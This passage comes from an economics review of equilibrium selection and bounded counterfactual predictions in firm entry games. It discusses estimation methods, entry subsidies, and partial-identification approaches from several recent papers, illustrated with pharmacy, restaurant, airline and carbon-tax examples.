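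Multiple equilibria were also more common when entry was expensive and firms recovered little when they left. A firm already in the market is then likely to stay, which discourages its rival. Multiple equilibria are most likely when firms can act at intermediate frequencies, because firms that can rarely act have little reason to respond to each other, and if they can act all the time, neither can convince the other that it will stay.

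In 99.49 percent of the cases with several equilibria, there were three: one in which firm 1 is usually in the market, its mirror image with firm 2, and one in which the firms behave identically. The first two are stable, meaning that a standard step-by-step calculation returns to them from nearby starting points, while the symmetric one is unstable. In the long run, both firms are present with the same probability in the two stable equilibria. But the share of time that firm 1 spends in the market differs between them by a median of 81 percentage points, so selection mainly determines which firm is there, as in the pharmacy example.

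### A selection rule hidden in a computer program

An economist may impose a selection rule on such a game without noticing. Blevins and Jeong simulated 500 datasets of 200 markets each and compared three ways of estimating the firms' payoffs. The maximum likelihood method assumes there is only one equilibrium and uses whichever one the computer finds. The two-step method first estimates the firms' probabilities of entering and leaving directly from the data, then looks for payoffs that explain them. The iterated method updates those probabilities and repeats the second step until the estimates stop changing. The table shows the average error in each estimate and how often each method found the equilibrium that generated the data.

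| Equilibrium in the data | Method | Monopoly profit (true value 2) | Effect of rival (true value −4) | Payoff from entering (true value −2) | Correct equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Assumes one equilibrium | −0.90 | +0.33 | −0.88 | 0% |
| Stable | Two-step | −0.02 | +0.04 | −0.02 | 99.6% |
| Stable | Iterated | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.01 | 100% |
| Unstable | Assumes one equilibrium | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 100% |
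| Unstable | Two-step | −0.01 | +0.02 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Unstable | Iterated | −0.16 | +0.79 | +0.02 | 0% |

When the data came from a stable equilibrium, the first method underestimated monopoly profit by 45 percent and overestimated the cost of entry by almost as much. This happened because the search started from the same values for both firms. If the firms are identical, every later step also treats them identically, so the search can only reach the symmetric equilibrium. The starting point therefore acted as a selection rule, and it was right only when the data came from the unstable equilibrium.

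The two-step method worked in both cases because it took the equilibrium from the data, but it assumes that all 200 markets are in the same equilibrium. Iterating improved the estimates slightly when the data came from the stable equilibrium, but led to the wrong equilibrium when the data came from the unstable one. Blevins and Jeong recommend using the two-step estimates to check whether further iteration is likely to settle on the same equilibrium.

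### An entry subsidy in the dynamic game

Even a perfect estimate of the old equilibrium doesn't determine the new one. Blevins and Jeong took 10,000 cases with several equilibria, started each in the stable equilibrium that favours firm 1, and subsidised entry. The subsidies are in units of the random influences on profit, and entry costs in the search ranged from 0 to 5. The last three columns show the median gap between the highest and lowest predictions for cases that still had several equilibria after the subsidy.

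| Subsidy | Cases still with several equilibria | Share of time with both firms, all equilibria | Share of time with both firms, stable equilibria | Firm 1's share of time in the market, stable equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8,641 | 0.129 | 0 | 0.804 |
| 0.5 | 7,340 | 0.132 | 0 | 0.802 |
| 1.0 | 5,268 | 0.137 | 0 | 0.804 |
| Enough to make entry costs fully recoverable | 1,977 | 0.169 | 0 | 0.818 |

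Firm 1 remains the one usually in the market if the firms stay in the same kind of equilibrium, but firm 2 usually takes its place if the subsidy moves them to the mirror-image equilibrium. Which of the two they play usually doesn't affect how often both firms are present, but Blevins and Jeong caution that this depends on the firms being identical. If the firms are unequal, the two stable equilibria could also differ in total entry.

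A larger subsidy makes selection less important because it leaves fewer cases with several equilibria. In some cases, Blevins and Jeong can prove that only one remains. If firms recover their full entry cost on leaving and get equally frequent chances to act, the equilibrium is unique at any discount rate when

$$|\theta_C| < 3.68\,r,$$

where $\theta_C$ is the effect of a rival on yearly profit and $r$ is the average number of chances each firm has per year to enter or leave. The figure 3.68 applies when the private influences follow the distribution behind the logit formula. A less strict version of the condition, which takes the discount rate into account, held in 61 percent of the 9,090 cases where making entry costs recoverable required a subsidy. The numerical search found a single equilibrium in 78 percent. In those cases, the economist can predict the long-run effect of the subsidy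 without assuming that selection is invariant.

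## What can be predicted about a policy without choosing a rule?

An economist who doesn't trust any selection rule can report the full range of equilibrium outcomes under a policy. The range shows how far the model and data narrow the prediction and how much is left for a selection rule to determine.

### The basic procedure

The economist takes one set of parameter values and repeatedly draws each firm's costs at random. For each draw, the economist finds every equilibrium under the new policy and records the lowest and highest values of an outcome, such as the number of entrants, across these equilibria. The economist then averages the lowest values over all the draws, and separately averages the highest values.

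Suppose the government again pays 0.1 to each restaurant that opens, so a restaurant earns 0.4 alone or 0.8 if both open. Three draws might look like this:

| Costs of the two restaurants | Equilibria | Lowest number open | Highest number open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.6 | both enter | 2 | 2 |
| 0.6 and 0.7 | both or neither | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | second restaurant alone | 1 | 1 |

The average is between 1 and 1.67 for these three markets, and between 1.12 and 1.44 over many draws.

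If the data are consistent with several parameter values, the economist repeats the calculation for each and reports the lowest and highest averages overall:

$$\Big[\ \min_{\theta}\ E\big(\min_{e} W(e)\big),\quad \max_{\theta}\ E\big(\max_{e} W(e)\big)\ \Big].$$

Here $\theta$ runs over the identified set, $e$ over the equilibria for a given draw, and $W$ is the outcome. If another set of revenues fitted the data equally well and gave a range of 1.05 to 1.30, the reported range would be 1.05 to 1.44.

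To measure a policy's effect, the economist should compare outcomes with and without it at the same parameter values. Suppose a policy raises the share of markets with service from 20 to 30 percent at one parameter value and from 50 to 60 percent at another. The range without the policy, 20 to 50 percent, overlaps the range with it, 30 to 60 percent, but the policy adds 10 percentage points in both cases.

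### When are the extreme equilibria enough?

The calculation is much easier when entry decisions are complementary, because the two passes described earlier give the lowest and highest values of any outcome that rises with entry. *Bounding Outcomes in Counterfactual Analysis* (Reguant and Pareschi, 2023) notes that Uetake and Watanabe used an entry game's lattice structure in 2014 to compute the lowest and highest outcomes of a policy, even though they had narrowed the parameters only to a set of possible values.

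Checking only the extreme equilibria can mislead in a cost-benefit calculation. In the earlier game with five firms, the equilibria were that nobody enters, firms 1 and 2 enter, firms 3 and 4 enter, or all five enter. Suppose these are the equilibria under a subsidy of 0.1 per entrant, and residents gain 0.4 in total once at least two firms are open. The gain to residents minus the subsidy is then 0 with no firms, 0.2 with two and −0.1 with five. An economist who checked only the equilibria with no firms and five firms would wrongly conclude that the subsidy can at best break even.

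With three or more competing firms, a least or greatest equilibrium may not exist. The economist then has to find every equilibrium or search for the extreme outcomes directly.

### Searching for the extreme outcomes

Reguant (2016) proposed the direct search, which Reguant and Pareschi develop further. A computer minimises and then maximises the outcome, subject to the conditions that define an equilibrium:

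$$\min_x\ W(x;\theta) \quad\text{and}\quad \max_x\ W(x;\theta), \qquad \text{subject to } G(x;\theta)=0,$$

where $x$ contains the firms' decisions and $G(x;\theta)=0$ says that they form an equilibrium. If the two answers differ, the game has more than one equilibrium. If they are equal, it could still have several with the same outcome.

An ordinary numerical search may stop too early and miss the true extreme, which would make the range too narrow. Reguant and Pareschi therefore replace each curved condition with straight-line segments just above and below it. Solvers can search such a problem exhaustively, and if they run out of time, they report how far the best answer could be from the true one. The segments let in some near-equilibria, so the bounds may be too wide, but they always contain the true range. The method takes the parameters as known.

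In a simple example, a dirty plant and a clean plant face a carbon tax. From Reguant and Pareschi's costs and demand, we can calculate that without a tax both plants operate and together emit 7.8 units. At a tax of $20, only one can survive, and emissions are 4.8 units if it is the dirty plant or 3.5 if it is the clean one. The tax therefore reduces emissions whichever plant survives.

Raising the tax from $19 to $21 has a less certain effect. Emissions fall slightly if the same plant survives at both rates, but rise from 3.5 to 4.7 if the dirty plant replaces the clean one. Reguant and Pareschi's test allows for such a switch. It determines the direction of an effect only if the ranges before and after the change don't overlap. Here they overlap, so the test can't determine whether emissions rise or fall.

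The range also depends on which equilibrium conditions the economist imposes. Reguant and Pareschi show two possible outcomes for taxes between about $5 and $22. But by our calculation, the clean plant would make money even with the dirty one operating at any tax below about $18, so it would have no reason to leave. If each plant must make its best choice given the other's decision, both outcomes are possible only between about $18 and $22.

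### A set of distributions over sets

Kline and Tamer (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, combine the basic procedure with a treatment of statistical error. They call the result the counterfactual predictive distribution set. It accounts for four things that the economist does not know:

- which equilibrium the firms will play
- the hidden part of each firm's profit
- which parameter values in the identified set are the true ones
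- the identified set itself, which the economist has to estimate from a limited sample.

The construction deals with these in order. For given payoffs $u$, let $S(u)$ be the set of equilibria, each written as a list of probabilities for the possible outcomes. Since a selection rule can mix equilibria in any proportions, the prediction for those payoffs is the set of all such mixtures, written $\text{co}\,S(u)$. Each mixture $s$ gives a value $t(u,s)$ for the outcome of interest, so the possible values are

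$$T(u)=\{\,t(u,s): s\in \text{co}\,S(u)\,\}.$$

Drawing $u$ many times from its distribution $F_\theta$ produces a distribution of these sets. Doing this for every $\theta$ in the identified set $\Theta_I$ gives the full object:

$$\{\,P_{u\sim F_\theta}(T(u)) : \theta\in\Theta_I\,\}.$$

In the last step, which is Bayesian, Kline and Tamer take a probability distribution over possible identified sets from an earlier estimation step and repeat the calculation for many draws from it. They prove that the influence of the economist's prior beliefs disappears in large samples if the earlier step is consistent and other conditions hold.

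The economist can then put lower and upper bounds on how often an event happens. After the subsidy of 0.1 for competing pharmacies, for example, firm 1 is present in at least 54 percent of markets and at most 70 percent. Bounding an average takes less computation than the formula suggests. The computer has to check only the separate equilibria, because an average over a mixture of them cannot lie outside the range of their values.

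The ranges for different outcomes cannot be added up. After the subsidy, each pharmacy is present in 54 to 70 percent of markets. Adding the two ranges would put the average number of pharmacies per market between 1.08 and 1.40, but the average is exactly 1.24 in any pure equilibrium, so one firm can reach the top of its range only if the other is at the bottom.

### Why allow firms to randomise?

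Kline and Tamer argue for allowing mixed strategies mainly because a policy can create a game with no pure equilibrium. Suppose firm 1 wants to enter only if firm 2 stays out, firm 2 only if firm 3 stays out, and firm 3 only if firm 1 stays out. If firm 1 enters, firm 3 stays out, so firm 2 enters and firm 1 wants to leave. If firm 1 stays out, firm 3 enters, so firm 2 stays out and firm 1 wants to enter. A method that allows only pure equilibria makes no prediction for this market, even if every market in the data had a pure equilibrium.

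They also recommend a broader concept, correlated equilibrium, in which firms may respond to related signals. Suppose both pharmacies have costs of 0.6 before any subsidy. An adviser picks "firm 1 enters", "firm 2 enters" or "neither enters" with equal probability and tells each firm only what it should do. A firm told to enter knows it will be alone. A firm told to stay out thinks its rival is equally likely to be in or out, so it expects zero profit from entering. Both firms are therefore willing to follow the advice, and the town has no pharmacy one third of the time, compared with one quarter in the mixed equilibrium.

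Correlated equilibria include every mixture of Nash equilibria, and linear programming can find the extreme ones quickly. But allowing them may widen the range of predictions. With the subsidy of 0.1, 1 percent of towns have no pharmacy if firms play pure equilibria. That share could be as high as 5 percent if firms can also play mixed equilibria, and 5.6 percent if they can play correlated ones.

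### Low-cost and other airlines

Kline and Tamer applied their method to US airline data from the last quarter of 2023. They grouped the airlines into two players, low-cost carriers and all others. They simulated a ban on each group and a subsidy to each. The predictions cover routes that connect the 100 busiest airports and fall between the 25th and 50th percentiles of market size. They set the subsidy at the top of the estimated range for how much a larger market adds to profit.

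The table shows the estimated ranges, using correlated equilibrium. The last column counts each group as one carrier, so its maximum is two.

| | No airline | Low-cost carriers present | Others present | Expected carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual data | 16.1% | 43.5% | 79.9% | 1.23 |
| Model, no change | 6.2–25.9% | 34.8–61.0% | 61.3–89.3% | 1.05–1.43 |
| Ban on low-cost carriers | 9.3–34.7% | 0% | 65.3–90.7% | 0.65–0.91 |
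| Ban on others | 23.6–64.0% | 36.0–76.4% | 0% | 0.36–0.76 |
| Subsidy to low-cost carriers | 3.0–17.4% | 58.1–84.5% | 58.7–88.9% | 1.25–1.66 |
| Subsidy to others | 1.4–12.1% | 33.3–60.6% | 85.9–98.2% | 1.24–1.55 |

The clearest result is that more markets would go unserved if the other airlines left. At least 23.6 percent would have no service, compared with 16.1 percent in the data, and the lower limit is still 19.1 percent after allowing for sampling error. The range for a ban on low-cost carriers includes the actual figure, so it doesn't establish that the ban would increase the share of unserved markets.

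Kline and Tamer also conclude that subsidising low-cost carriers would do little for unserved markets, but subsidising other carriers could help. The evidence for this contrast is weaker because the two ranges, 3.0 to 17.4 and 1.4 to 12.1 percent, mostly overlap. Comparing the two subsidies at each parameter value would be more informative.

Most of the uncertainty about the bans' effects comes from the airlines' profits, not from equilibrium selection. When one group is banned, the other decides alone, so there is no equilibrium to select. Yet the predicted share of unserved markets still spans 25 percentage points under one ban and 40 under the other. Sampling error adds little to most of the ranges.

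Selection is also unlikely to explain the range of 6.2 to 25.9 percent for unserved markets without a policy change. If the two groups reduce each other's profits, a market has service in all of its pure equilibria or in none, so parameter values that fit the data exactly would predict 16.1 percent. Kline and Tamer got almost the same results with pure equilibria, so the wide range probably includes parameter values that fit only approximately.

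After the parameters were estimated, all the calculations took less than an hour on ordinary consumer hardware. The computer solved the game once for a grid of possible payoffs and then looked up the answers.

### Bounds with fewer assumptions about costs

Kline and Tamer need a distribution for the hidden part of profits, which may be estimated. Gu, Russell and Stringham (2022), as summarised by Li (2026) in *Identification and Counterfactual Analysis in Incomplete Models with Support and Moment Restrictions*, instead replace the unknown distribution with a finite list of cases. This loses no information when outcomes are discrete, because many costs then lead to the same behaviour.

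In the pharmacy example, a subsidy of 0.1 raises the cost limits for entry from 0.4 and 0.8 to 0.5 and 0.9. These four limits divide the possible costs into five intervals, and only the interval that a firm's cost falls in matters. With two firms, there are 25 combinations of intervals, and a linear program can search over their probabilities.

The prediction depends heavily on the assumption that costs are uniformly distributed. Suppose we know the revenues and see both firms in 16 percent of markets, firm 1 alone in 48 percent, firm 2 alone in 32 percent and neither in 4 percent. If no firm that stayed out had a cost between 0.4 and 0.5, the subsidy might leave the share of markets with both firms at 16 percent. If every firm that stayed out while its rival entered had a cost in that interval, and the rival's cost was below 0.5, the share would rise to 96 percent. With uniform costs, the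 predicted share was 25 percent.

Kline and Tamer point out that the method of Gu and colleagues covers fewer kinds of question than their own. It predicts averages of the firms' decisions but not their profits, and it doesn't cover a direct change to the profit function, such as a subsidy that depends on entry.

Lazzati and colleagues assume no formula for profits, only the direction of each effect, such as that a larger market encourages entry and a rival discourages it. They list every conceivable pattern of behaviour for a pair of firms across the market conditions in the data. With four possible outcomes under each of three sets of conditions, there are 64 patterns. The assumptions rule out some of these, such as both firms entering under poor conditions and neither entering under better ones. The researchers then use a linear program to find weights on the remaining patterns that reproduce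 the data.

The same program can find the largest share of markets in which a given outcome could be an equilibrium, even if the firms don't play it. This can help a government decide whether to change firms' incentives or only their expectations. Suppose the unsubsidised restaurants always play the Pareto-worst equilibrium. Both then open in 33 percent of markets, although "both enter" is an equilibrium in 49 percent. Persuading them to coordinate could raise the share in which both open by at most 16 percentage points, and any further increase would require a change in costs or revenues. Lazzati and colleagues' method gives an upper limit on the share of markets in which "both enter" is an equilibrium, without assuming a distribution of costs. The gap between the two shares limits how much persuasion could achieve, but it doesn't show that persuasion would work.

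Their method can also make such predictions for market conditions outside the data if the distribution of firms' profit functions is the same there. In games between competitors, a pure equilibrium is sure to exist only in special cases, such as when there are two firms or when only the number of rivals matters.

### Estimation and prediction in one step

Li avoids simulating the policy at all. The method treats the unseen outcome under the policy as another hidden variable, alongside the firms' costs. The economist combines the conditions for equilibrium in the data with those for equilibrium under the policy, and adds an equation that defines the quantity of interest. For the expected number of entrants $\tilde\theta$, that equation is

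$$E\Big[\sum_j \tilde Y_j-\tilde\theta\Big]=0,$$

where $\tilde Y_j$ is 1 if firm $j$ enters under the policy. The range for $\tilde\theta$ then comes from the same methods that economists use for an identified set of profit parameters.

This approach doesn't require the full distribution of hidden costs. For example, an economist could assume only that the hidden part of profit has a median of zero. Li shows how to model mergers, changes in market size and the entry of a new competitor. A new competitor has its own unknown costs, so the economist must also make an assumption about them.

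Profits create a technical difficulty because a firm's entry shows that it expected to make money but puts no upper limit on how much. Earlier proofs that such methods use all the information in the data required the relevant quantities to be bounded. Li proves that without bounds, the method may include some extra parameter values, but no reliable statistical test could distinguish them from the true identified set. This holds if the economist explicitly states every restriction on what is possible, instead of leaving some implicit in conditions on averages. The paper doesn't apply the method to data, so it doesn't show how wide the ranges would be in practice.

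An economist can also add a selection rule to Li's equations, for example by assuming that each market keeps its old equilibrium wherever that is still possible. If firm 1 had won every dispute between the pharmacies before the subsidy, this rule alone would narrow firm 1's predicted presence after the subsidy from 54–70 percent to 66–67 percent.

### From a range to a single prediction

Jun and Pinkse (2020), in *Counterfactual prediction in complete information games*, derive the narrowest valid bounds and compare ways of choosing one number within them. The simplest is to take the midpoint. Another is to put a Dirichlet prior on the possible probabilities, weighting each combination before seeing which is right. A third, which they judge "the least of several evils", is to choose the probabilities with maximum entropy, which are the most even ones that the bounds allow. The last is to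 minimise the worst possible error, subject to a constraint on entropy.

For example, suppose two pharmacies have uniform costs as before, but firm 1 earns 0.9 alone and 0.5 beside its rival, while firm 2 earns 0.7 and 0.3. Firm 1 is then alone in 47 to 63 percent of markets and firm 2 in 19 to 35 percent. Each range spans 16 percentage points because 16 percent of markets are disputed.

| Method | Firm 1 alone | Firm 2 alone | Implied winner of disputes |
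|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 55% | 27% | each firm half the time |
| Maximum entropy over outcomes | 47% | 35% | always firm 2 |

Applying maximum entropy to the probabilities of the four market outcomes moves the two firms' shares as close together as possible, so every disputed market goes to the less profitable firm. Few economists would choose that rule deliberately. Applying maximum entropy instead to the choice between the two equilibria at given costs gives each equilibrium a probability of one half.

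In both cases, a selection rule would give the same prediction, but the justification can differ. An economist may choose the midpoint because it can't be wrong by more than 8 percentage points, without believing that firms select an equilibrium by coin toss. This is sensible if errors in either direction are equally harmful. The midpoint doesn't show which outcome is more likely, so the economist should still report the full range.

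### Choosing parameters that make disputes rare

In *Counterfactual Analysis Under Partial Identification Using Locally Robust Refinement*, Canen and Song (2021) narrow the range of predictions by discarding parameter values instead of equilibria. They keep the values in the identified set at which the prediction changes least when the selection rule changes slightly.

In a two-firm entry game, the selection rule matters only in disputed markets. The measure of sensitivity that Canen and Song minimise is therefore

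$$Q=\tfrac14\,\Pr(\text{costs fall in the region of multiplicity after the policy}).$$

The refinement leaves the effect of competition unrestricted and, for each value of that effect, sets the other parameters to minimize $Q$. Suppose two sets of parameters fit the data equally well and have the same competition effect, but one implies disputes in 16 percent of markets after the policy and the other in 4 percent. The refinement selects the second, so the range for firm 1's presence shrinks from 16 percentage points to 4.

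This approach replaces an assumption about selection with one about profits: that the true parameters are among those that make disputed markets rare. It isn't a selection rule, because it doesn't determine which firm wins a disputed market. Canen and Song state that the data don't support this assumption over the alternatives and that the narrower range doesn't measure what can be learned from the data. They suggest using the approach alongside the full identified set.

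It is hard to see why real firms' costs would satisfy the assumption. The refinement also depends on the policy, because $Q$ measures disputes after the policy change. An economist comparing two subsidies might therefore use different profit parameters for each, although the firms are the same. The refinement also doesn't always help. In the pharmacy example with uniform costs, the probability of a dispute is the square of the competition effect, which the refinement does not change.

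### Are wide bounds useful?

Canen and Song argue that a large identified set can be of little use for policy, and that economists then add restrictions they can only weakly justify. Kline and Tamer see the set's width as a real feature of markets in which firms' decisions depend on one another. Reporting a single number would hide that uncertainty.

Only some policy predictions require a selection rule. For the subsidy to competing pharmacies, an economist can predict total entry just as well without a rule, but can't tell whether firm 1 will serve more markets or fewer.

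In other cases, choosing a rule would not solve the problem. The predicted range for unserved markets after a ban on all airlines except low-cost carriers is too wide for planning replacement services. A selection rule could narrow this range only at the estimation stage, by excluding some profit parameters, and a wrong rule might exclude the true ones.

Whether a range of predictions is too wide to be useful depends on the decision. The subsidy to complementary restaurants changes the number of entrants by between −0.04 and +0.60 per market, depending on the selection rule. A government that needs at least 0.7 more restaurants per market to justify the expense can reject the subsidy without choosing a rule. If 0.2 would be enough, it has to judge which equilibrium the restaurants will play.
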